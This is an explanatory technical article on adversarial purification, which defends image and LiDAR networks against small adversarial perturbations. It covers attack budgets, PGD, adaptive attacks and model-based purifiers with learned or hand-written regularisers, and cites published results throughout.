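# Purifying adversarial inputs with variable-splitting optimisation and learned regularisers

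## What it means to purify an adversarial input

Adversarial purification is a way of protecting a trained neural network from *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an input that an attacker has chosen so that the network gives a wrong output. A separate function, the *purifier*, processes each input before the network receives it, and aims to remove the perturbation while leaving the rest of the input as it was. The network itself does not change. Some purifiers are based on the mathematics engineers use to restore noisy signals. Others rely on a large generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic data.

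### Adversarial perturbations

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, the image classifier they attacked, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, prints these figures beside the pictures.

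Goodfellow and his co-authors use a weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network, to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the sum runs over $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. Shifting each of 100,000 inputs by only 0.007 therefore raises the sum by $700m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by only about $2m$ if the weights are all about equally large.

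An adversarial perturbation is unlike ordinary noise, and training a network on noisy images does little to protect against it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images of handwritten digits, while one they had trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2%.

The same thing happens with LiDAR, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. A LiDAR scan is a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points, in which a detector network finds cars and pedestrians. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) attacked two such detectors on KITTI, a collection of recorded street scenes, by moving each point at most 10 cm. The detector PointPillars kept 10.59% of its clean score, and another detector, SECOND, kept 65.48%. With a 5 cm limit, the figures were 33.02% and 90.91%, so the harm from a given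 displacement depends heavily on the detector.

Many networks for *semantic segmentation*, the task of labelling every part of a scan ("road", "car", "person"), take a *range image* as input instead of the point cloud itself. A range image typically has 64 rows and 1,024 columns. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) describe the conversion in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*. A point's direction from the sensor determines its pixel, and the pixel stores the distance, so changing a pixel's value moves the point towards or away from the sensor.

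### Budgets, norms and projected gradient descent

Write $x_{\text{clean}}$ for the untouched input, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $y = x_{\text{clean}} + \delta$ for what the system receives. The *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and "largest" needs a norm, a rule for measuring size. Two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon .$$

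The first, the max norm or $\ell_\infty$ norm, caps the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker may change all of them by $\epsilon$ at once. The $\ell_2$ norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. The 10 cm limit in the LiDAR example combines the two, since it caps the $\ell_2$ length of each point's displacement separately.

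The same numerical budget allows perturbations of very different sizes under the two norms. A 64 × 1,024 range image has 65,536 pixels, so a max-norm budget of 0.1 allows an $\ell_2$ length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{65{,}536} = 25.6$. Gkillas and colleagues report both kinds of budget in their LiDAR-SHIELD tests of LENet, a segmentation network. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, on SemanticKITTI, a benchmark of labelled street scans. LENet scored 64.7 on clean scans, 41.7 under an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 9, and 43.9 under one with a max-norm budget of 0.1. A robustness figure is nearly impossible to interpret without its norm, and papers sometimes name the wrong one. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025), which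 introduces the small LiDAR purifier DU-AP, calls its budget an $\ell_2$ one, but its formula caps each pixel separately, which makes it a max-norm budget.

Some attacks do not keep the perturbation within a fixed budget. Bouras and colleagues generate whole adversarial range images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step. Their images differ from matching clean ones by as much as 1.98 at a single pixel, compared with 0.028 for a budgeted attack that did similar damage. Purifiers designed for small perturbations have no obvious way to correct such inputs.

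Let $f$ be the network, $t$ the correct label and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $L(f(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta), t)$ within the budget $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. The panda perturbation came from the method that needs the least computation, the *fast gradient sign method*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, whose sign at each pixel shows whether raising or lowering that pixel increases the loss, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the method is designed for speed and does not try to find the smallest perturbation that works.

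*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and has become the standard attack. For a max-norm budget, each step is

$$\delta^{(j+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta^{(j)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta^{(j)}),\,t\big)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which brings the perturbation back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it out. For the max norm this means clipping each entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For the $\ell_2$ norm it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$, and the step then uses the gradient scaled to unit length in place of its sign. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs; descending on the negative loss is the same thing.)

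The case for using PGD as a benchmark is empirical. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that the search might have missed isolated perturbations with much higher losses.

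The strength of a PGD attack still depends on its settings. In the LiDAR-SHIELD tests, PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.3 reduced LENet's score from 64.7 to 38.3. Square Attack had less information, since it tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, but it reduced the score to 19.5 with the same budget and 1,000 queries. PGD probably did less damage because it took 40 steps of size $\epsilon/40$ from the clean image, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if all 40 steps pushed it the same way. The damage an attack does is therefore only a lower bound on what a better attack could do, which matters for every defence that reports a PGD score. These results contradict Gkillas and colleagues' description of gradient-based attacks as giving an upper bound on the risk.

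### A purifier in front of a frozen network

A purifier $P$ turns the received input $y$ into an estimate $x = P(y)$, and the network then computes $f(x)$. The system usually can't detect whether an input has been attacked, so clean inputs pass through the purifier too, and a good purifier barely changes them.

The main alternative is *adversarial training*, which changes the network and leaves the input as it is. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation, with $\theta$ standing for the network's parameters:

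$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta),\,t\big)\Big].$$

In practice, each training step first runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation of every example, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed examples correctly. This optimises the security goal directly, because if the inner maximum is small, no perturbation within the budget does much harm. However, it requires extra computation at every step and usually reduces accuracy on clean data. In 2017 results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Later networks do better, but adversarial training still has both drawbacks.

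Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, argue that most adversarially trained networks resist only the kind of attack they were trained on, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *ZeroPur*. A purifier doesn't require retraining the network, so an operator can put one in front of a network that somebody else built and later replace the purifier without changing the network. A purifier that learns only from clean data is also not trained against any particular attack.

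However, the purifier adds computation for every input and may blur away detail that the network needs. Attackers can also target the purifier itself. Most purifiers are networks, or at least functions with usable gradients, so an attacker who can differentiate through $f$ can often differentiate through $P$ as well. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that earlier purifiers usually performed worse than adversarial training, especially against attackers who knew the defence.

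### What the attacker knows

How well a purifier appears to work depends on what the attacker knows about it. It helps to separate three levels.

The least informed attacker knows only the network. They maximise $L(f(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta), t)$ as if no purifier existed, so the perturbation is not designed to get past one. The published attack on DU-AP is of this kind, because its loss is computed using only the segmentation network.

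An attacker at the middle level knows about the purifier and has an approximation $\tilde P$ of it. They maximise $L(f(\tilde P(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta)), t)$. The approximation might be a similar purifier that the attacker has trained, or the real purifier with a rough substitute for its gradient. Defenders sometimes test at this level for practical reasons. Nie and his co-authors explain that computing an exact gradient through a purifier that runs for many steps needs memory in proportion to the number of steps, so earlier evaluations used approximate gradients or attacks that need no gradients.

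An attacker with full knowledge of both the purifier $P$ and the classifier $f$ maximises $L(f(P(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta)), t)$ directly. This is an *adaptive attack*, meaning one designed against the complete defence. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it is most informative when the attack is adaptive.

The usual terms obscure these differences. A *white-box* attacker has the gradients and a *black-box* attacker has only the outputs, but a paper can call its attack white-box when the attacker has the network's gradients and doesn't know about the purifier. A black-box attacker who queries the whole system, however, gets outputs that reflect the purifier.

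Mądry and his colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much an attacker's knowledge alone can change measured accuracy, even without a purifier. They attacked one adversarially trained network with the same budget and the same 7-step PGD, varying only the source of the gradients. Accuracy was 86.0% with gradients from an ordinarily trained copy of the network, 64.2% with gradients from a separate adversarially trained copy, and 50.0% with the network's own gradients. The first figure is almost the same as the clean accuracy, so on its own it would suggest that the attack had failed.

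### Denoising as an inverse problem

A forward problem is to compute an effect from its cause, such as what a sensor records given a clean signal and a disturbance, while an *inverse problem* is to infer the cause from the effect. In ordinary denoising, the simplest inverse problem, we know only $y = x_{\text{clean}} + \text{noise}$ and have to split it into its two unknown parts to recover $x_{\text{clean}}$.

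If a pixel in a range image reads 20.3 m and the disturbance could be up to half a metre, the true distance could be anywhere from 19.8 m to 20.8 m. A purifier that only tries to stay close to the reading will return 20.3 m and change nothing. To choose among these distances, it also needs a preference for some clean inputs over others. If the neighbouring pixels all read about 20.0 m, the surface is probably a wall and 20.0 m is a sensible guess. But if the pixel belongs to a thin pole just in front of the wall, the same preference does harm because it moves the pole back into the wall. The preference is an assumption about what clean data look like, and where it is wrong, the purifier will damage a good input.

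Gkillas and colleagues formulate DU-AP as a denoising problem that balances closeness to the received range image against a preference for plausible images. But methods that remove ordinary noise may not remove an attacker's perturbation. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* that perturbations behave more like features of the data than like noise. They give the example of tensor networks, compact factorisations of an image that work well against Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If the factorisation has to match the received image closely, it reproduces the perturbation too.

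### Two meanings of "model-based"

In signal processing, a *model-based* method derives its algorithm from an explicit mathematical model of the data and of how it became corrupted. Similarly, a model-based purifier is derived from an explicit optimisation problem. DU-AP is a model-based purifier. It contains a small trained network, but the optimisation problem determines where that network sits and what it does.

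Part of the purification literature uses "model" to mean a trained generative model. Liu and colleagues classify purifiers that depend on one, including diffusion purifiers, as "external model-based". Lin and colleagues call their method "model-free" because it needs no pretrained generative model and no particular dataset. A signal-processing engineer would still call it model-based, because it minimises an explicit objective. One term of that objective ties the estimate, plus an allowance for the perturbation, to the received image, and another ties the estimate to a coarser reconstruction.

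## The objective: a data term, a regulariser and what each assumes

A model-based purifier begins with a description of how the received input came about. The *prior* $p(x)$ gives the probability of each possible clean input $x$ before the system has received anything. The *likelihood* $p(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of receiving $y$ when the clean input is $x$. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability of each clean input given what arrived:

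$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)} .$$

The *MAP estimate* (for "maximum a posteriori") is the $x$ that makes this probability largest. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum, and $p(y)$ drops out because it is the same for every $x$:

$$P(y)=\arg\min_x\;\big[-\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(x)\big].$$

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, derive their purifier in this way. They regard the adversarial input as a disturbed measurement of the clean one, and they take the prior from a pretrained diffusion model. The general form, which covers purifiers with much simpler priors too, is

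$$P(y)=\arg\min_x\; D(x;y)+\lambda R(x).$$

The *data term* $D$ penalises distance from the received input, the *regulariser* $R$ penalises estimates that don't look like clean data, and the prior weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

If the disturbance is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, Bayes' rule also fixes $\lambda$. The negative log-likelihood is then $\|y-x\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, and multiplying the whole objective by $\sigma^2$ gives $\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+\sigma^2R(x)$, so $\lambda=\sigma^2$. Doubling the noise's standard deviation therefore makes $\lambda$ four times as large. In purification the noise level isn't known, so designers tune $\lambda$ on examples or learn it. Many also use an $R$ that isn't the negative logarithm of any carefully estimated density. Bayes' rule then explains the form of the objective but doesn't guarantee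 that its minimiser is the most probable clean input.

### The forward operator is the identity

In most inverse problems, the sensor changes the signal before noise is added. The measurement is $y=Ax_{\text{clean}}+\text{noise}$, where the *forward operator* $A$ represents this change. In deblurring, $A$ averages neighbouring pixels. In a fast MRI scan, $A$ converts the image into spatial frequencies and keeps only some of them. The data term becomes $\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|_2^2$. Much of the difficulty lies in undoing $A$, since many different images can match a scan exactly when it omits half the frequencies.

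An additive attack gives $y=x_{\text{clean}}+\delta$, so the measurement operator $A$ is the identity. Every pixel is measured, and moving an estimate closer to the data takes one line of arithmetic per pixel.

This makes the computation easier, but it also removes useful information about which parts of the input to trust. An MRI engineer knows which frequencies the scanner skipped, and can rely on the prior for those and on the measurement for the rest. An additive attack allows no such division, because the perturbation can lie anywhere in the image. For any candidate $x$, the perturbation $\delta=y-x$ would explain the received input exactly. The objective therefore ranks candidates by how $D$ scores the difference $y-x$ and how $R$ scores $x$. Without the regulariser, the minimiser is $y$ itself, and without the data term, it is the most plausible input, regardless of what the system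 received.

### Choosing the data term

Each data term corresponds to a likelihood, and so to an assumption about how the perturbation is distributed. The squared distance $\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2$ corresponds to independent Gaussian noise, in which small changes to every pixel are common and a large change to any one pixel is very unlikely.

A hard limit corresponds to an attacker with a budget. Suppose every perturbation with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$ is equally likely and anything larger is impossible. The negative log-likelihood is then a constant inside the budget and infinite outside it, and the objective becomes

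$$P(y)=\arg\min_x R(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-y\|\le\epsilon .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is no longer needed, because rescaling $R$ does not change the solution. The purifier returns the most plausible of the inputs the attacker could have started from.

The absolute distance $\|y-x\|_1=\sum_i|y_i-x_i|$ corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. It suits attacks that change only a few pixels by a lot, but is poorly suited to max-norm PGD, which shifts almost every pixel by a similar small amount.

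The LiDAR pixel in front of a wall shows how differently these terms behave. Suppose that the neighbouring pixels suggest a distance of 20.0 m, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.1 m. Let the squared term assume noise of standard deviation 0.2 m, the hard limit allow 0.2 m, and the absolute term use a Laplace scale of 0.2 m. The MAP estimates for different readings are:

| Reading | Squared distance | Hard limit | Absolute distance |
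|---|---|---|---|
| 20.03 m | 20.01 m | 20.00 m | 20.03 m |
| 20.30 m | 20.06 m | 20.10 m | 20.05 m |
| 25.00 m | 21.00 m | 24.80 m | 20.05 m |

With the squared distance, the estimate always lies a fifth of the way from 20.0 m to the reading, so a 5 m spike still leaves an error of 1 m. With the absolute distance, the pull towards the reading is equally strong at any distance, so small discrepancies remain unchanged and large ones are almost completely removed. The hard limit instead removes small discrepancies, including genuine ones, and corrects a spike by at most 0.2 m. Underestimating the attacker's budget therefore prevents the estimate from reaching the clean input, while overestimating it allows the regulariser to change clean inputs more.

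Some recent purifiers for photographs set a hard limit on how much the image may change. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) use gradient steps to increase an image's likelihood under a diffusion model, while keeping the change within a fixed budget $\eta$. They argue that the budget keeps the result closer to real data than ordinary diffusion purification does.

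Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, search an $\ell_2$ ball around the received image. Their regulariser is a reconstruction error: they add Gaussian noise to a candidate, denoise it, and measure how far the result lies from the candidate, averaged over several draws of noise. Because a trained denoiser has errors of its own, some candidates may score well by accident. The purifier therefore minimises the worst score within a small radius of each candidate:

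$$P(y)=\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho_{\text{sam}}}R(x+e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-y\|_2\le\rho_{\text{pur}} .$$

A candidate whose whole neighbourhood scores well ranks above one that scores well only at an isolated point. Hoang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the result approaches a local peak of the data density as the noise shrinks.

The purifier's search radius $\rho_{\text{pur}}$ need not match the attacker's budget, and under a max-norm attack the search region and the attacker's region also have different shapes. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An $\ell_2$ ball containing every perturbation of at most 8/255 per value needs a radius of at least $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. That ball also contains images in which a single pixel has changed from black to white, which the attacker could not produce.

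Other purifiers include a data term in the objective but omit it from the algorithm. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) state the full MAP objective, with a Gaussian data term as its simplest case. But the basic algorithm they test starts at $y$ and takes a fixed number of steps towards denoised versions of the current image, with no penalty for leaving $y$. The number and size of the steps therefore determine how far the estimate can move. Stopping early keeps the estimate near $y$, as a data term would, but without stating an assumption about the perturbation.

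### An attack is not noise

All the likelihoods above assume that $\delta$ is drawn at random, independently of the image and the network, but an attacker chooses $\delta$ after looking at both. For a range image with 65,536 pixels, a perturbation that follows the network's weights, as in the weighted-sum example, can move the sum $\sqrt{65{,}536}=256$ times as far as Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length typically does. The squared distance gives both perturbations the same score because it depends only on their length.

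The MAP derivation can't provide a security guarantee by itself, because no fixed likelihood stays correct when the attacker can adapt. If the attacker runs a fixed algorithm $a$, then $y=a(x_{\text{clean}})$, $p(y\mid x)$ puts all its probability on $a(x)$, and purification means running the attack in reverse. But the algorithm depends on the label, the network and the budget, and an adaptive attacker makes it depend on the purifier as well. A designer who builds a purifier from a model of one attack gives the attacker a reason to switch to another.

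The objective also omits the downstream network $f$. Two estimates can be equally far from $y$ and equally plausible but receive different labels. A small average error per pixel is therefore weak evidence that a purifier has worked, because the remaining error may lie in the direction to which $f$ is most sensitive.

A simple data term is still useful, because it stops the purifier from replacing the input with something unrelated, and a good regulariser may remove a perturbation that the data term models incorrectly. Experiments are needed to measure how much robustness remains.

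### Learning a likelihood from attacks

Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, replace the formula for the data term with a trained model of what adversarial perturbations look like. They call the method AAOpt. Its objective is

$$-\log p(x)-\lambda_{\text{pert}}\log p_{\text{pert}}(x-y),$$

where $p(x)$ comes from a diffusion model of clean images and $p_{\text{pert}}$ from a second model, which they train on the differences between adversarial images and clean ones. The weight multiplies the data term here, and dividing through by it recovers the usual form.

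The estimate starts at $x=y$ and moves by gradient steps until it settles on an $x$ that looks like a photograph and differs from $y$ by what looks like an adversarial perturbation. At each step, the purifier mixes the current residual $x-y$ with fresh Gaussian noise, and a network predicts the noise from the mixture. The difference between the predicted and actual noise gives a direction for changing $x$ that, on average, makes the residual more like the perturbations in the training set. A similar calculation with the clean-image model gives the direction that makes $x$ itself more plausible.

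This addresses the weakness of the squared distance, since two residuals of the same length can now receive very different scores. Wesego and Rooshenas reran AAOpt for *TARO*. With AAOpt, the classifier correctly labelled 85.1% of CIFAR-10 images under an adaptive PGD attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255, and 91.5% of clean images. Without a purifier, it scored 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack.

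A better test of the learned likelihood is to add it to an otherwise unchanged purifier. *TARO* uses a prior that combines a diffusion denoiser's outputs at several noise levels, and it can run with or without AAOpt's perturbation model. With two noise levels and the same max-norm attack, adding the perturbation model changed robust accuracy only slightly, from 88.3% to 86.9%. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5, it raised robust accuracy from 69.2% to 88.2%.

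Wesego and Rooshenas reached 89.0% in the same $\ell_2$ test with no perturbation model, which weakens the $\ell_2$ gain as evidence for modelling the attack. They changed the regulariser instead, adding a penalty for disagreement between the denoised images at different noise levels. These PGD attacks also approximated the gradient through the purifier. A smaller test, on 128 images, used AutoAttack (a widely used collection of attacks) with gradients through the whole purification. In that test, the perturbation model raised robust accuracy from 71.1% to 87.5%. The learned likelihood seems to help most where the prior alone is weakest.

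A perturbation model is trained on the results of running a chosen attack on many images, so it depends on that attack in a way that purifiers trained only on clean data do not. If the norm, budget or search method changes, the residuals may no longer resemble the training set. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge this dependence and give it as a reason for developing a purifier without a perturbation model. Advocates of purification make a similar complaint about adversarial training, though here an operator can retrain the perturbation model without changing the classifier. Despite this dependence, AAOpt kept 85.4% robust accuracy against an attack that uses smooth, low-frequency changes to defeat diffusion purifiers, though the test used only 64 images.

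### Estimating blur, occlusion and distortion

Some attacks are hard to describe as adding a perturbation to an image. An attacker can put a blurring film over a camera, stick a printed patch on a road sign, or warp the image slightly. We can still define $\delta$ as the difference $y-x_{\text{clean}}$, but Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *NAPPure* that this difference may be very large. A budget large enough to allow it also allows plausible images from several classes, so the purifier may return a clean-looking image of the wrong class.

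The received image is modelled as $y=T(x_{\text{clean}},u)$, where the defender knows the type of transformation $T$ but not its parameters $u$. For blur, $u$ is a small grid of averaging weights. For occlusion, it is the pattern, position and size of a square patch. For distortion, it is a field of arrows showing how far each pixel has moved. The problem again includes a forward operator, but the operator is now partly unknown, as when a photographer tries to sharpen a picture without knowing how the camera shook.

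Applying Bayes' rule to $x$ and $u$ together gives three terms:

$$\min_{x,u}\;R(x)+\lambda_1\phi(u)+\lambda_2\|y-T(x,u)\|_2^2 .$$

To compute $R$, Nan and colleagues add noise to the image $x$, run a diffusion denoiser, and take the squared distance between the result and $x$. The penalty $\phi$ is smallest when the transformation does nothing, so a clean image needs no correction. For blur, this transformation is a grid with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, and for occlusion it is a patch of size zero. The algorithm starts with $x=y$ and no transformation, then alternates gradient steps in $x$ and $u$, with 500 of each in the main experiments. A patch's position and size have no usable gradient, so a small network trained on randomly patched images replaces $T$ for occlusion.

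The additive attack is the special case $T(x,u)=x+u$, and working it through connects this objective with the earlier ones. With $\phi(u)=\|u\|_2^2$, the best $u$ for a given $x$ is $\lambda_2(y-x)/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, and substituting it back leaves

$$R(x)+\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}\|y-x\|_2^2 ,$$

which is the ordinary squared-distance objective. If instead every $u$ is equally likely, without limit, the best choice is $u=y-x$, the reconstruction is perfect for every $x$, and the data term disappears. Nan and colleagues use this second case to argue that earlier purifiers, which simply increase an image's likelihood, contain a hidden assumption that the attack is additive. (They print the minimiser as $x-y$, which has the wrong sign.)

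They tested the method on 512 images from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The blur attack used a 5 × 5 grid, the patch covered 7 × 7 of the image's 32 × 32 pixels, the distortion moved pixels by up to 1.2 positions, and the additive attack had a max-norm budget of 24/255. For comparison they ran DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, and the likelihood maximisation of Chen and colleagues, without the diffusion-based classifier that belongs to their full method. Robust accuracy, in per cent, was:

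| Defence | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 53.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 79.1 |
| NAPPure, correct type given | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure-joint, type not given | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

Likelihood maximisation works well against additive perturbations, but against the patch it scores the same as no defence. A patch that covers part of a sign may look natural to a model of images, so increasing the likelihood would do little to remove it. NAPPure's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it scored 66.4% against blur, compared with 60.2% for likelihood maximisation, and practically tied with adversarial training on patches. Nan and colleagues suggest that traffic signs depend more on crisp outlines,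 which blur and distortion damage most.

In their tuning runs, which used distorted traffic signs aimed at the unprotected classifier, a data term that described the corruption wrongly was far worse than none. Accuracy was between 45% and 48% with no data term ($\lambda_2=0$) and reached 57% with good weights. It fell to 4% when a heavy penalty ($\lambda_1=10$) prevented the algorithm from estimating any distortion while the data term stayed strong ($\lambda_2=5$). In that setting the method is an ordinary purifier with the identity as its forward operator, and the data term holds the estimate to an image whose pixels are in the wrong places.

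The defender still has to know what kind of transformation to expect. NAPPure-joint relaxes this requirement by chaining all four types together and learning how strongly to apply each. It had the highest robust accuracy when the attacker combined all four, at 54.5% compared with 30.0% for DiffPure. But it reached only 66.4% against the additive attack, while likelihood maximisation reached 79.1%. Each extra transformation gives the algorithm more ways to explain the received image, including wrong ones. The model also has no parameters for corruptions outside the four types, such as glare, so the algorithm can't estimate them.

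### Regularisers written by hand

Before researchers could train a network to recognise clean data, they described clean data with formulas. The best known is *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}| .$$

As a prior, total variation assumes that most neighbouring pixels are equal and a few differ sharply. Adding a random $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ to every pixel of a flat range image of 64 × 1,024 pixels raises the total variation from zero to about 13,000, whereas a vertical edge of height 1 running through all 64 rows adds only 64. Minimising total variation therefore removes scattered changes while mostly preserving large edges. Squaring the differences would penalise an abrupt step much more than a gradual slope of the same height, so the purifier would blur every edge.

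Total variation still distorts thin objects more than wide ones. With a squared data term and prior weight $\lambda$, it shifts the values in a strip $w$ pixels wide towards the background by $2\lambda/w$. A car ten pixels wide shifts by $0.2\lambda$, but the pole in front of the wall, if it is one pixel wide, shifts by $2\lambda$. Total variation also tends to turn gentle slopes, such as a road surface, into a series of small steps.

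*Sparsity* applies a similar idea to an image's wavelet coefficients. A wavelet transform $W$ rewrites the image as a combination of patterns of various sizes and positions, and a typical photograph needs only a few large coefficients. The regulariser is $R(x)=\|Wx\|_1$. If $W$ preserves distances and the data term is half the squared distance, the minimiser is obtained by moving every coefficient of the input towards zero by $\lambda$ and setting to zero any whose magnitude is below $\lambda$. This shrinking rule is a proximal operator, which the next section defines. It removes perturbations spread thinly over many coefficients but mostly keeps those that alter the large ones.

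A *low-rank* regulariser treats the image as a matrix and assumes that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The usual penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each basic pattern contributes. A 64 × 1,024 matrix of rank 10 takes 10,780 numbers to describe instead of 65,536, which leaves much less room for an arbitrary perturbation but also less room for real detail, such as a cyclist. According to Lin and colleagues, Entezari and Papalexakis found in 2022 that plain tensor decompositions, which extend the idea to arrays with more than two dimensions, remove high-frequency perturbations well. However, an attacker who knows this can use lower frequencies.

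### The total-variation defence

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, used total variation to defend ImageNet classifiers. Their purifier kept a random selection of pixels and looked for an image with low total variation that agreed with them. The forward operator was therefore no longer the identity, since the purifier deliberately discarded the other pixels and used the regulariser to fill them in. Because the selection was random, an attacker couldn't predict which pixels would be kept.

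They solved the problem with split Bregman, a splitting method that Goldstein and Osher published in 2009. It copies the differences between neighbouring pixels into a separate variable, then updates the image and the copy in turn, with a correction that gradually forces the copy to match the image's actual differences. So one of the earliest optimisation-based purifiers already alternated between updates as today's unrolled purifiers do, but it used a fixed formula where they use a trained denoiser.

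Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had the network but didn't know about the defence, and 90% when the attacker didn't have the network's parameters. They thought that total variation, and a related method that rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, worked well partly because both involve randomness and partly because nobody could differentiate through them.

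Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the purifier's exact derivative. They ran the input through the real purifier, computed the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applied that gradient to the original input as if the purifier were the identity function. Because the purifier selected pixels at random, they averaged the gradient over many selections. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered.

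The purifier's objective helps explain why the attack works with a substitute as crude as the identity. The data term keeps $P(y)$ close to $y$, so the identity approximates $P$ reasonably well. A weaker data term would make the approximation worse and the attack less effective, but it would also damage clean images.

### Tensor networks without a trained prior

Some purifiers still work without a trained prior. The tensor-network method of Lin and colleagues fits a compact factorisation to each received image, using no other data. It first rearranges an image of $2^D\times2^D$ pixels into an array with $D$ dimensions, then writes each entry as a product of $D$ small matrices. A single-channel image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes an eight-dimensional array with four positions along each dimension. If the matrices are at most 16 × 16, the factorisation describes all 65,536 pixels with at most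 8,192 numbers.

A compact factorisation with a squared data term suits Gaussian noise, so Lin and colleagues first try to make the perturbation more Gaussian by repeatedly replacing each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, and the histograms of adversarial perturbations in 512 ImageNet images did become more Gaussian as the images shrank. If the signs are random, each round of averaging also halves the perturbation's standard deviation, so three rounds cut it to an eighth. The method then fits a factorisation to the small image and works back up to full size.

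Each larger scale $d$ has a different objective, to keep the perturbation from returning. With $y_d$ for the received image at that scale, $x_d$ for the estimate and $U$ for enlargement to the next scale, it is

$$\|y_d-(x_d+\delta^*)\|_2+\|U(x_{d-1})-x_d\|_2 .$$

The second term is a regulariser that the method builds from a coarser version of the image. The purifier finds the allowance $\delta^*$ in the data term by running a small attack, using a few gradient steps to search for the change, within a limit $\eta$, that most affects the structural similarity between the estimate and the received image. NAPPure chooses its allowance to account for the received image as well as possible, whereas this method chooses $\delta^*$ to make the match harder, so that the estimate doesn't simply converge to $y_d$. Because $\delta^*$ isn't the true perturbation, as Lin and colleagues accept, the method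 relies heavily on the coarser reconstruction to steer the estimate.

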